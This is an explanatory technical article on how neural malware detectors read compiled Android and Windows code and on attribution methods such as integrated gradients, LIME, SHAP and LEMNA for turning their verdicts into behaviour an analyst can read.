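# Translating what neural malware detectors learn from compiled app code into behaviour an analyst can read

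## How Android apps are compiled and how neural networks read them

A malware detector is a program that labels other programs malicious or benign. Many recent detectors are neural networks that learn to do this from large collections of known examples. Some work directly on compiled code, without anyone choosing in advance which properties of a program matter. The output is usually a single number. Researchers try to explain these detectors by connecting that number to things a person can read and check, such as the functions an app contains, the data they access and the conditions under which they run.

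Suppose a detector scores a flashlight app at 97% malicious. A security analyst can infer from this score that the app has something in common with the malware in the training data. The app might send text messages to premium-rate numbers or copy the contact list to a server, or it might be harmless and merely contain an advertising library that is also found in a lot of malware. The analyst can't tell which from the score, so someone has to take the app apart. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that analysing a single program can take more than ten hours. How much of that work a network could save depends on what its input contained, which in turn depends on what the compiler left in the file.

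### From source code to the APK

Programmers write Android apps mostly in Java or Kotlin, but the phone never receives this source code. *Tools, not Rules* (Barack, 2024) describes how it is converted. A compiler first turns the source into bytecode for the Java virtual machine. A Google tool, d8 or R8, then converts this into DEX bytecode (also called Dalvik bytecode, after Android's original virtual machine) and writes it to .dex files. The build packs these into an APK, the package that users install. Finally, a compiler on the phone can translate the DEX bytecode into instructions for that phone's processor. Detectors work on the APK because that is what an app store or analyst has.

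An APK is much like a ZIP archive. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sort its contents into four groups in *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*. The manifest declares the app's name, its components and the permissions it requests, which are rights to use protected resources such as text messaging. The DEX files hold the main code, native libraries hold machine code, and resources include images and screen layouts. Attackers sometimes hide code in an image file, as Liu and colleagues note, so a detector that reads only the DEX files can miss the malicious code.

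According to the Android Open Source Project's specification, a DEX file starts with a header, followed by tables of strings, types, fields, methods (functions that belong to a class) and class definitions, and then a data area that contains the instructions. A call instruction holds a 16-bit number that gives the called method's position in the method table, and the entry there points to the method's class and to its name in the string table. The instructions themselves contain no names. Because the tables are sorted and list only what the file refers to, the number for the Android function `sendTextMessage()` usually differs from app to app. An analyst's tools immediately look up the name, but a network that takes raw bytes has only the number at the call instruction, while the name is stored far away in the same file.

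Call instructions also identify methods by a 16-bit index, so those in one DEX file can refer to at most 65,536 methods. Big apps therefore ship several DEX files. An example in Android Developers' *apkanalyzer*, the manual page for a tool that inspects APKs, has two, with 59,598 and 8,042 method references.

### Four bytes, decoded

Soi, Sanna and colleagues (2024) give a short example of compilation in *Enhancing android malware detection explainability through function call graph APIs*. The Java statement `int x = 42` becomes the four bytes `13 00 2A 00` in hexadecimal. In Smali, a text notation that writes each DEX instruction in words and register names, the same instruction is `const/16 v0, 42`.

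| Byte | Role | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | opcode (which operation to perform) | `const/16`: put a 16-bit constant into a register |
| 00 | destination register | `v0` |
| 2A | low byte of the constant | 2 × 16 + 10 = 42 |
| 00 | high byte of the constant | 0 × 256 = 0 |

The byte order follows from the instruction layout in the Android Open Source Project's *Dalvik executable instruction formats*. The instruction consists of two 16-bit units. The first holds the opcode in its lower half and the register number in its upper half, and the second holds the constant. DEX files store the lower byte of each unit first. The compiler did not use the shorter `const/4` because that instruction has only four bits for its constant, enough for −8 to 7, as listed in the opcode table in the project's *Dalvik bytecode format*.

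The variable's name and some of its type are already gone. A programmer who wrote `char c = '*'` could get the same four bytes, because 42 is the character code of the asterisk. The byte `2A` is also the opcode `goto/32`, a jump, when it starts an instruction, and an asterisk when it appears inside a string. A byte's meaning depends on where it appears, which matters a good deal for networks that take bytes as input.

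Disassembly mechanically translates bytes into Smali, one line per instruction. Decompilation goes further and rebuilds something like Java source, with loops and conditions. Commercial tools such as PNF Software's do this for DEX code. The rebuilt source may not look much like what the programmer wrote, because DEX files contain no comments and keep line numbers and local variable names only as optional debugging information.

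R8, which developers typically use for release builds, removes more. In Barack's example, it deleted logging code that could never run, along with its text strings, merged three small functions into the function that called them, and renamed `goToUrl` to `a`. But R8 can rename only what belongs to the app, because the phone needs the original names to find Android's own functions. After an ordinary release build, the most informative words left in the code are therefore often the names of API calls, which are calls from the app to functions that the operating system or a library supplies.

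### Call graphs and control-flow graphs

Analysts also draw code as graphs. Take a small function:

```
static void tick(int ready) {
    if (ready == 0) { pause(); } else { send(); }
    log();
}
```

In slightly simplified Smali it looks like this, with `v0` holding the value of `ready`:

```
    if-nez v0, :other       # jump to :other if v0 is not zero
    invoke-static pause()
    goto :end
:other
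    invoke-static send()
:end
    invoke-static log()
    return-void
```

A control-flow graph maps the orders in which blocks of instructions can run. Here it has four blocks: the test, the call to `pause` with the jump after it, the call to `send`, and the call to `log` with the return. Arrows lead from the test to `pause` and `send`, and from both to `log`. A call graph is coarser because its nodes are whole functions. In it, `tick` has arrows to `pause`, `send` and `log`. An analyst can see from the call graph that `tick` may send something, but not that it does so only when `ready` is not zero. If the malware waits for a trigger, that condition may be what the analyst most wants to find.

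Free tools produce both kinds of graph, and Androguard's *Getting Started* lists a script for each. The graphs can be incomplete, though. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of `AsyncTask`, an Android class for background work. When the app's code calls `execute()`, Android runs the app's function `doInBackground()`. No line in the app calls that function, so a tool that follows only the visible calls will leave out the arrow to it.

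To find out how common such gaps are, they built call graphs for 1,000 apps from 2023 with 13 static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. They then ran each app for five minutes with random input and logged which methods ran. On average, the tools missed 61% of those methods. Random input reached only 8% of an average app's methods, so the count of missed methods is a lower bound. It is unclear whether the 61% figure would also hold for the code that never ran. The Scylla malware starts its payload through an Android scheduling service, and only 4 of the 13 tools could trace a path to the trigger.

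These results cast doubt on a claim by Soi and colleagues, who extract call graphs with Androguard and write that static analysis is sure to produce the entire graph. Androguard was not among the 13 tools, but there seems little reason to expect it to avoid the same problem.

### Windows executables

Much of the research on byte-level networks used Windows programs, which are structured differently from Android apps. A Windows executable, in the Portable Executable (PE) format, opens with an old MS-DOS header. This ends in a pointer to the PE header, which can lie anywhere in the file and points to the sections that hold code (usually named `.text`), data, and resources such as icons. An import table names the functions that the program takes from Windows libraries, and these names help an analyst in roughly the way that Android API names do in DEX. The code is machine code, and the program's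 own functions are often identified only by their addresses. Raff and colleagues stress that a compiler or an attacker can reorder the sections, and the functions within the code section, without changing what the program does, provided the addresses still match.

### Five forms of input

A neural network computes with numbers, so every detector must turn a program into numbers. Liu and colleagues re-implemented 12 Android detectors, six of them neural networks and six using simpler learning methods. Ten of the 12 use API calls, and only one takes the bytecode itself as input.

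The simplest input is a checklist of hand-chosen features. The detector receives a row of ones and zeros, where each one means that the app requests a certain permission, calls a certain API function or contains a certain web address. Drebin, an early Android detector, works this way, which makes its inputs readable. The row records that `sendTextMessage()` occurs somewhere in the app, but not which function calls it, where it falls in the order of calls, or under what condition it runs. The row also omits anything that nobody thought to put on the list.

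An opcode sequence lists an app's instructions in order, without their operands. `const/16 v0, 42` becomes `const/16`. A call to `sendTextMessage()` becomes `invoke-virtual`, and so does a call that changes the colour of a button. A network trained on these sequences may learn patterns in the order of instructions, and some detectors treat opcodes like words in a sentence. But the sequences contain no API names, so an explanation based on them can't cite any.

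A network can receive an app as a graph of nodes and arrows, where the nodes stand for functions or API calls. HinDroid, one of the 12, records among other things whether two API calls occur in the same block of code. Graphs preserve relations that a checklist loses, but they usually omit constants and most individual instructions. They are also incomplete, as Samhi and colleagues found, and take a lot of computing time to build. On average, the tools in their study finished the call graph within an hour for only 58% of the apps.

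A detector can also treat bytecode as an image. Each byte, a number from 0 to 255, becomes a grey pixel, and a network designed for photographs processes the result. DexRay keeps the pixels in one long strip, whereas other systems fold the strip into a rectangle. Raff and colleagues raise several objections to the rectangle that seem right, including that someone has to choose its width. With a width of 256, each pixel sits directly above the pixel for the byte 256 places later in the file, and the network treats the two as neighbours though they may be unrelated.

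Rescaling a picture is worse, because it averages bytes. The average of `12` (the opcode `const/4`) and `28` (`goto`) is `1D`, which is `monitor-enter`, an instruction for locking an object. A rescaled image can therefore contain operations that are not in the program. An image that isn't rescaled keeps every byte, but it doesn't show where each instruction begins.

The remaining form is raw bytes. The network receives the file as one long sequence, cut off at some maximum length, and nothing else is lost at the input stage. Using raw bytes requires no expert to choose features and no parser that can handle deliberately malformed files. But the network doesn't get the information a parser would supply, such as instruction boundaries or the names that the index numbers refer to.

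### MalConv

An early example of this approach is MalConv, a network that Raff and colleagues built for Windows programs. Its first layer, called an embedding layer, is in effect a table with one row for each possible byte value. Each row holds eight numbers (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018, *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*). The network replaces every byte of the file with the numbers from that byte's row, and training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network.

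Using the byte's own value instead of an embedding would work poorly, because arithmetic on it would treat 27 and 28 as nearly the same, while in DEX the opcode `27` throws an exception and `28` jumps. An embedding removes this problem, but it still gives `2A` the same eight numbers whether the byte is a constant, a jump or an asterisk. Only a layer that takes in the surrounding bytes can separate these uses.

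That layer is a convolution. MalConv cuts the file into windows of 500 bytes that do not overlap, so each window comes to 500 × 8 = 4,000 numbers. A filter is a set of 4,000 learned weights. The network multiplies each number in the window by its weight and adds up the products, and the sum is large when the window resembles the pattern that the weights encode. The same filter goes over every window in the file. MalConv has 128 filters, and each is "gated", which means that a second set of weights scales the result up or down. For filter *k* and window *j*:

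```
h_k(j) = (w_k · x_j + b_k) × σ(v_k · x_j + c_k)
m_k    = the largest h_k(j) over all windows j
```

Here `x_j` is the window's 4,000 numbers, `w_k` and `v_k` are the two sets of weights, and `b_k` and `c_k` are learned constants. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second line is global max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response to each filter across all the windows in the file. The last layers turn the 128 maxima into a score.

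Raff and colleagues chose the maximum rather than the average because a telling piece of code may occur only once in a large file, and averaging would dilute its effect. Taking the maximum also makes a verdict easier to explain, because it limits how much of the file can contribute. MalConv takes at most 2 MB, divided into 4,195 windows, and Suciu and colleagues point out that no more than 128 of these can contribute to the verdict. Those windows cover at most 64,000 bytes, about 3% of a full-length input, and can be listed. In Raff and colleagues' sample, more than half were in the file's header.

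Max-pooling should also make a pattern's position irrelevant, which suits a format whose parts can move around, but strictly this holds only for moves by a multiple of 500 bytes. If a function shifts by one byte, each of its bytes is matched with a different weight, and a window border can split an instruction.

Trained on two million files, MalConv reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malware and on benign files) of 94.0% on test files of the kind researchers can collect publicly, and 90.9% on files from an antivirus company. The network is shallow because memory was limited and because versions with up to 13 convolution layers did worse. Batch normalisation, a standard technique for stabilising the training of image networks, prevented the network from learning. Raff and colleagues suspect that the mixture of text, code and images in one file caused this, which would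 be another reason not to treat programs as images.

### MalwareFormer

A current counterpart is MalwareFormer, which Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) also tested on Windows programs in *Bytes to Threats*. It is a transformer, a network whose layers use self-attention. For each position in a sequence, self-attention computes a weighted mixture of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. MalwareFormer first shortens the byte sequence with a convolution and then applies 12 transformer layers. Each layer attends only within a limited window, but at six of the layers the network also merges neighbouring positions, so later windows span more of the file. It then averages over the remaining positions and computes the score. The starting weights came from a model trained on the bytes of image files, which sped up training considerably.

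In the main comparison, each network received the first 50,000 bytes of a file. MalwareFormer classified 98.35% of the 30,233 test files correctly, against 95.71% for MalConv and 97.98% for AvastNet, another convolutional network. With 200,000 bytes, its accuracy rose only to 98.48%. The paper gives two different figures for 50,000 bytes, 98.13% and 98.35%, so most of the apparent gain may be noise.

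MalwareFormer's errors were not spread evenly across the test files. Entropy measures how random a file's bytes are, on a scale from 0 to 8. Packing, which hides code in compressed or encrypted form until the program runs, pushes entropy towards 8. Among the test files with an entropy above 7, MalwareFormer missed only 0.08% of the malware but raised a false alarm on 14.24% of the benign files. Eljamal and Hendawi conclude that the network has come to associate randomness itself with malware. An analyst could not learn what such a file does from the bytes behind the verdict, because encrypted bytes show no behaviour.

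MalwareFormer is in one respect harder to explain than the older MalConv. MalConv's classification depends on at most 128 windows, which can be listed. MalwareFormer averages every position after 12 layers of mixing, so there is no such list for its classification.

Its input would also have to change for Android. Each entry in a DEX method table takes eight bytes, so the table of 59,598 method references in the larger file of the `apkanalyzer` example fills 476,784 bytes. The table comes before the first instruction, so a network that read only the first 50,000 bytes would receive no code from this file. A byte-level detector for Android has to start reading later in the file or read far more of it.

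## What translating a learned feature into a readable behaviour requires

MalConv's verdict depends on at most 128 windows of bytes, which an analyst can list, but the list doesn't describe what the program does. Suppose a similar network for Android flags a flashlight app, and one of the windows its verdict depends on falls inside a function that copies the contact list to a server. The analyst has to find that function from the network's numbers, work out from its instructions that it uploads contacts, and then decide that a flashlight app has no reason to do so. Any of these three steps can fail even if the other two would have been easy.

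### Locating the code

How precisely anyone can locate the code depends on how much of the file reaches the network. With DexRay's strip of grey pixels, it is very little. Daoudi, Samhi and colleagues (2021), in *DEXRAY*, join all of an app's DEX files into one strip and then shrink it to 128 × 128 values, because their network needs inputs of equal size. For an app with 8 MB of DEX files, the loss is easy to work out:

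```
8 MB                = 8 × 1,024 × 1,024 = 8,388,608 bytes
128 × 128           = 16,384 values
8,388,608 / 16,384  = 512 bytes per value
```

Each value in the strip covers 512 bytes of code. An instruction like `const/16 v0, 42` takes four bytes, so one value can stand for 128 such instructions. If each value takes up one byte, the strip is 0.2% of the original size, and a vast number of different stretches of code produce the same shade of grey. Some resizing methods average all 512 bytes. Others mix only a few of them and skip the rest, so most of the code can't affect the verdict.

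Even a perfectly accurate score for every value would therefore only lead the analyst to a stretch of 512 bytes, which might hold several small functions or part of the string table. DexRay's network is coarser still, since each filter in its first layer spans 12 neighbouring values, or 6,144 bytes of this file. The malicious function may be short and obvious to anyone who opens it, but the network's numbers don't identify which function to open.

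When Daoudi and colleagues shrank the strip to as few as 256 values, which would be 32 KB per value here, detection performance fell by at most 5%. A detector can evidently do well on an input from which nobody could recover any instructions.

### Reading the code

*FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an explanation that identifies exact positions but is still useless. DAMD, an Android detector that takes an app's opcode sequence as input, classified one app as malware with 100% confidence. The researchers then used LIME, a standard method that alters the input many times and records how the score changes, to find the ten opcodes out of 28,245 that contributed most to the malware classification. These were scattered through the sequence, and nobody can tell what an app does from ten isolated opcodes.

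An analyst can open the app at those positions and read the surrounding code, but this takes time. One estimate, by He and colleagues, is roughly 92 minutes per malware sample. It comes from an experiment described in *RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022), in which 72 participants worked on two small programs, of 146 and 207 lines of C, neither of which was malware. They had to find the input that makes each program print a success message. The 33 experts averaged 92 minutes for both programs together, and the 39 novices averaged 340 minutes.

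Mantovani and colleagues also defined experts partly by speed. The slowest person who said they reverse engineer often took 172 minutes, and anyone faster counted as an expert. But the participants had no decompiler or debugger, and the screen blurred all but one block of instructions at a time, which must have slowed them down.

So the 92 minutes are not a time per malware sample, but they do indicate how long reading code takes by itself. The participants had all the instructions available and knew what they were looking for, and the experts still took about three-quarters of an hour per small program. Other figures vary a lot. Five analysts who helped He and colleagues took about 26 minutes per sample on Windows malware that had 71 functions on average. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes* (2019) cites 39 minutes for answering common questions about decompiled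 snippets of under 150 lines, and a source cited by Raff and colleagues gives more than ten hours for a full analysis. Presumably the time depends mainly on the program's size and how much the analyst wants to know about it.

### Judging the code

SMS Backup & Restore is a real Android app that makes copies of its user's text messages. It reads them through the ordinary `READ_SMS` permission, as its developer explains in SyncTech's *Why are some messages missing from the backup?* Now compare a backup app that stores its copies online with spyware that steals messages. Both can do exactly this:

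```
request READ_SMS and INTERNET
query content://sms            # read the stored messages
open an HTTPS connection
write the messages to it
```

Suppose a detector flags this code, and the analyst finds it and reads it correctly. The resulting description is "reads all text messages and uploads them", which is true of both apps.

Google counts an app as spyware if it collects data for anything other than a function Google's policies allow, or without adequate notice or consent. Android's *Malware Policy* likewise lists sending personal data off the device "without adequate disclosure and consent" among the aims of malware. Google's rules for text-message permissions allow exceptions for backup apps if backup is the app's core function and the developer declares it. Whether data collection is permitted or malicious therefore depends on purpose and consent, which are not API calls.

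Some of the evidence for them is in the code. The backup app might upload to an account the user signs into, after a screen that explains what will happen, while the spyware sends every new message to a fixed address and hides its icon. Other evidence is outside the file, such as in the app store description and the developer's declaration to Google. Who installed the app can also matter. Someone who secretly puts a legitimate backup app on a partner's phone to read their messages is using it as spyware, and no analysis of the file could reveal that.

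*AppContext* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) measured how much the evidence in the code can add. Its main example is MoonSms, a greetings app with malware inserted into it. The app calls `sendTextMessage()` when the user taps the Send button, as it is meant to. It also makes the call when the phone's signal strength changes between 11 pm and 5 am, and when the app starts at least 12 hours after an earlier connection. The API call and the permission are the same in all three cases, but in the last two the message goes to a known malicious server.

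Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 202 malicious and 633 benign apps to label individual sensitive calls as malicious or benign. Given only the called function and the permission, it found 37.3% of the malicious calls, and 79.0% of the calls it flagged were malicious. Adding the triggering event and the conditions raised these figures to 84.8% and 94.8%. Given only the triggering event and the conditions, it found 77.3% of the malicious calls.

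Yang and colleagues labelled every sensitive call inside a known malicious package as malicious, even one that only pauses a media player, so the classifier may partly have learned the traits of known malware families. A trigger also doesn't show whether an upload is malicious, since an honest backup app may upload at night on a schedule its user chose.

### Can scored opcodes identify a behaviour?

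Many explanation methods give each input element a score for its contribution to the verdict. A short argument suggests that such scores can't produce a description of behaviour by themselves:

1. A score gives an amount of influence, not a meaning.
2. A single opcode has no malicious meaning.
3. Therefore a list of scored opcodes doesn't identify any behaviour.

Little follows from the premise about scores, although it is true by definition, because a score belongs to an element that can have a meaning of its own. If the entry for `SEND_SMS` on Drebin's checklist gets the highest score, the analyst learns something about the app from the entry's name, while the score shows only how the entry ranks. What an analyst can learn from the scores therefore depends on what the elements are.

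The second premise seems right for opcodes. `invoke-virtual` occurs in practically every app. Even `xor-int`, which malware often uses to decrypt hidden text, has many harmless uses, such as computing checksums.

The conclusion still doesn't quite follow, because opcodes that have no meaning on their own can have meaning together, as letters do in words. If the top-scoring opcodes formed a loop that loads a byte, applies `xor-int` and stores the result, an experienced analyst might well suspect decryption. The argument also needs the premise that the opcodes are scattered or that the behaviour depends on operands the detector never received. The opcodes were scattered in He and colleagues' example. Operands are missing from every opcode sequence, so an analyst might recognise decryption in one but could never recognise the sending of a text message.

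The raw bytes of a DEX file also include web addresses and names like `sendTextMessage`, spelled out in its string table. A byte-level network could respond to these, and if the bytes that spell `sendTextMessage` scored highly, the analyst could read the name. Analysts value such text. One analyst interviewed for *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2021) begins by extracting the Windows API functions that a program refers to, because they reflect what the programmer meant it to do. Another extracts strings to find domains to block.

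The argument therefore holds for most lists of opcodes but not for bytes in general. Even so, a highlighted name is only about as useful as a ticked box on Drebin's checklist, since neither shows where the app uses it. If the input is a resized image, the 15 letters of `sendTextMessage` are lost among the 512 bytes that each value represents. The name also identifies only an operation, which MoonSms used harmlessly in one place and maliciously in two others.

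### Semantic capacity

An explanation of a detector's verdict can include only as much of a program's meaning as survives in the detector's input, a limit He et al. call semantic capacity. They reason, correctly, that a method which examines only the detector can't restore what the input left out. If two apps produce the same input, the detector gives them the same score, and any explanation that depends only on the input and the network is also the same. For example, if the input is a checklist and the same boxes are ticked for a backup app and for spyware, no scoring method can separate them.

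He and colleagues also claim that more abstract inputs give explanations with lower semantic capacity. This holds when one input can be computed from the other. For example, the opcode sequence can be derived from the bytecode but not the reverse, so explanations based on opcodes have less capacity.

Opcode sequences and checklists don't fit on a single scale of abstraction. He and colleagues rate DAMD's opcode sequence as high in capacity and Drebin's checklist as low. The sequence preserves the order of instructions, but only the checklist contains API names. A resized strip of bytes doesn't require an expert to choose features, and it retains hardly any meaning.

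Their ranking makes more sense if capacity includes the ability to point back into the app. A position in the opcode sequence leads to a function, where the analyst can read names and constants that the network never received. FINER, their own system, uses this by scoring whole functions. But in that case the meaning comes from the program and its reader, not from anything the network learned. It seems clearer to treat the two abilities separately:

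| Detector's input | Can an explanation name an operation? | Can it point to a place in the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of permissions and API calls | Yes | Only if someone searches the app for every matching call |
| Opcode sequence | Rarely | Yes, to an instruction |
| Raw bytes | Sometimes, through readable strings | Yes, to a byte |
| 8 MB of bytes resized to 16,384 values | Hardly ever | To about 512 bytes at best |

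### Explaining the verdict and explaining the program

An explanation's fidelity is how well it reflects what the detector used, and its intelligibility is how well an analyst can understand it and act on it. An explanation can have one without the other. Ten scattered opcodes may be exactly what the detector used but mean nothing to an analyst. "This app steals contacts" is clear, but it is unfaithful if the detector based its verdict on an advertising library. Fidelity and intelligibility don't have to conflict. In an appendix, He et al. concede that detectors with hand-chosen features are easier to explain faithfully and that the explanations are easier to read.

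Explaining the verdict means showing why the detector gave an app its score, while explaining the program means describing what the app does, which doesn't depend on the detector. For example, when Daoudi and colleagues obfuscated apps with a tool that renames functions and encrypts strings, among other things, the share of malware that DexRay detected fell from 95% to between 13% and 17%. If the tool worked properly, the malware still did the same things, so a correct description of the program would not change. A correct explanation of the verdict would have to change for the apps that DexRay no longer detected.

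The answers can also differ when the detector is right. Suppose a detector flags MoonSms because the app can send text messages. A faithful explanation might highlight the call behind the Send button, and an analyst who looked there would find nothing wrong.

Developers who want to repair a detector need to know why it gave its verdict. Analysts mostly need to know what the app does, but the reason for the verdict can also help them. If the detector based its verdict on an advertising library and analysts find nothing harmful in the app, they have a good reason to dismiss the alarm.

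### What analysts look for

Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed 21 professional malware analysts from 18 companies in 2020 and could classify 20 of them by main objective. Eight extract potentially malicious behaviour, such as the files a program changes and the servers it contacts. Seven track attackers' tactics and techniques across many pieces of malware. Two write reports, two sort malware into families, and one compiles lists of addresses and files to block. Most of the analysts examine 5 to 20 samples a week.

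A maliciousness score meets none of these objectives. One analyst said clients want to know what a program can do, such as log keystrokes or take screenshots. A detector that has learned only to separate malware from benign files may not need to distinguish these capabilities, so its internal numbers may not reflect them.

In *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026) turned the workflow from these interviews into four tasks for language models. A model has to choose which functions to inspect, link evidence in the code to malicious capabilities, combine the evidence into behaviours, and decide whether the app is malware after all. The tasks are close to locating, reading and judging, with reading split in two.

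People also find it hard to judge whether behaviour is malicious. One of Yong Wong and colleagues' interviewees warned that anyone who runs malware in a test environment must already know what Windows and Adobe software normally do, or they will mistake ordinary activity for an attack. All five common workflows in the study include running the program at some point. Analysts do this partly because some malware downloads its later stages from a server. An explanation of a verdict on the original file can't describe that code, because the file doesn't contain it.

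## Importance scores for bytes, instructions and image pixels

The list of windows behind a MalConv verdict shows an analyst which bytes could have affected it, but not how much each one did. Attribution methods try to measure this by giving a score to every element of the input, such as a byte, an opcode, a pixel or a box on a checklist. The score is positive if the element pushed the verdict towards "malicious" and negative if it pushed the other way.

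*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) divides explanation methods into white-box methods, which use the network's internal weights, and black-box methods, which rely only on submitting inputs and recording outputs. A detector's developer can use either kind, but someone who can only send files to another company's detector is limited to black-box methods.

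### Gradients

The gradient of the detector's score y with respect to an input element x_i, written ∂y/∂x_i, is the rate at which y changes when x_i changes slightly. One backward pass through the network, the calculation also used in training, produces the gradients for all elements at once, so gradients are among the methods that need the least computation.

A network's output can be flat around the input that needs explaining, so the gradient there can be zero even for a feature that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network function that replaces negative numbers with zero. As x rises from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1.

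Malware detectors often classify apps with very high confidence. DAMD classified He and colleagues' example app as malware with 100% confidence, so small changes to the app's opcodes would hardly change the score. If only the network's last step is flat, all gradients shrink by the same factor and their ranking stays the same. Flat regions deeper inside the network are worse because they can wipe out the importance scores of some elements without affecting others.

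### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, is to collect gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x:

```
IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα
```

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves from the baseline to the input. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its integral over α is 1/2, and multiplying that by 2 − 0 gives a score of 1, the full rise in f.

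The scores from integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′), and using more steps if they don't.

What "nothing there" means is less obvious for a program. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) considered two baselines for a version of MalConv that reads 1 MB: a file full of zero bytes, and an empty file, which the network receives as a long run of a special padding symbol. They chose the empty file because the network gave it practically no malware score, while the file of zeros scored 20%.

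The choice of baseline affects every score. If a detector rates a file at 97%, the scores add up to about 0.97 with the empty baseline but 0.77 with the zero-byte one. The zero-byte baseline also gives every zero byte in the file a score of zero, because x_i − x′_i is zero. This includes two of the four bytes in `13 00 2A 00`, the instruction that puts 42 into a register.

### From the embedding back to the byte

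The gradient has to be taken at MalConv's embedding layer, which replaces each byte with eight numbers, because a slight increase in a byte's own value, such as an opcode, has no meaning. Each byte therefore gets eight scores, for a total of about 8.4 million (1,048,576 × 8) in the 1 MB version.

Getting one score per byte requires combining its eight scores. Suppose they are 0.05, −0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.03, −0.01, 0 and 0.02. Their sum is 0.08 and their mean is 0.01. Demetrio and colleagues take the mean, which ranks the bytes in the same order as the sum would. The sum seems better, though, because it preserves completeness, whereas the means add up to only an eighth of the change in the detector's score. Soi and colleagues, whose detector represents each of 20 API calls by 25 numbers, add up the 25 scores for each call.

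Adding the scores of an instruction's four bytes gives a score for the instruction, and adding the scores of many instructions gives a score for a function or a section of the file. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so a function with a total near zero may still contain bytes that mattered a lot.

MalConv's max-pooling makes its importance scores sparse. For each of the model's 128 filters, max-pooling keeps only the window with the highest activation, so plain gradients give non-zero scores to at most 128 windows. Integrated gradients can give non-zero scores to more windows, because the window with the highest activation may change along the path from the baseline to the input.

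### LIME

LIME, the method that picked out ten scattered opcodes in He and colleagues' example, doesn't need access to the network's weights. It works as follows:

1. Make several hundred copies of the input and blank out a random selection of elements in each.
2. Run the detector on every copy and record its score.
3. Fit a linear model g to these scores, counting copies that resemble the original more heavily.
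4. Use the weights in the linear model as the scores of the elements.

The third step minimises this sum over all copies x̃_j, where π is larger for copies closer to the original:

```
Σ π(x̃_j) × ( f(x̃_j) − g(x̃_j) )²
```

A linear model is easy to read, and near a particular input it may approximate a complicated network well. Warnecke and colleagues used 500 copies, however, which is very few for code. An app with 28,245 opcodes has 28,245 weights to estimate, so a huge number of different linear models would fit all 500 results perfectly. Their implementation adds a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, but which weights stay nonzero depends heavily on which elements the program happened to blank out. When they ran LIME repeatedly on the same DAMD inputs, the 50 top-scoring opcodes from different runs had on average only 4% in common. Gradients and integrated gradients give the same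 scores every time.

Blanking a few suspicious features in malware often makes it look benign, but blanking features in a benign app hardly ever makes it look malicious. If none of the copies changes the verdict, the linear model has nothing to fit. When the detector was a neural network that uses Drebin's checklist, only 31% of the benign apps had at least 5% of their copies classified as malware. Warnecke and colleagues show one benign app for which SHAP, a related method described below, gave every feature a score of zero. The same could happen with malware that a detector misclassifies as benign, which a developer would particularly want to explain.

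### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are input elements and the payout is the detector's score. Adding the real elements to the baseline one at a time can change the score at each step. An element's Shapley value is the change in score when that element is added, averaged over all possible orders.

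Nobody computes exact Shapley values for a file by going through every order of its elements, because there are too many. Three elements can be ordered in 6 ways, ten in about 3.6 million, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. If each byte of a 1 MB file is an element, even a single order takes over a million runs of the detector.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is a family of methods for approximating Shapley values. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, follows the same steps as LIME but chooses the weights π so that the regression yields Shapley values. Like LIME, it therefore has difficulty estimating many thousands of weights from a limited number of copies. GradientSHAP combines ideas from SHAP with integrated gradients, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of explanation methods in security.

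Some of the copies used in these calculations are also no longer valid code. An app with half its bytes blanked out, for example, may be unlike anything in the training data, so the detector's score for it may not mean much. Integrated gradients have a similar problem, because a point halfway between the padding symbol and a real byte doesn't correspond to any byte.

### LEMNA

LIME treats each element as contributing independently, which is a poor assumption for code. For example, the three bytes `83 ec 1c` form a Windows or Linux instruction that reserves 28 bytes of working memory, and no single byte has that meaning. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) designed *LEMNA* for such sequences. Like LIME, it is a black-box method that blanks out elements and fits a simple model to the results, but its simple model differs in two ways.

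One change is a constraint called fused lasso, which keeps the weights of neighbouring elements close together. If β_j is the weight of the j-th of M bytes, the program must satisfy

```
|β_2 − β_1| + |β_3 − β_2| + … + |β_M − β_(M−1)| ≤ S
```

When S is small, neighbouring bytes have nearly the same weight, so they move up or down the ranking together. An analyst is then more likely to see a whole instruction than a single byte from the middle of one.

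The other change replaces the single linear model with a weighted mixture of K linear models:

```
f(x) ≈ π_1(β_1·x + ε_1) + … + π_K(β_K·x + ε_K)
```

In this formula, β_k is the list of weights in the k-th linear model, π_k is that model's share in the mixture, and ε_k is random error. The boundary between "malicious" and "benign" may bend sharply near the input, and several linear models can follow that bend more closely than one can. The program fits the mixture by alternating between assigning each copy to a linear model and re-estimating the models. The explanation comes from the linear model that best fits the area around the input.

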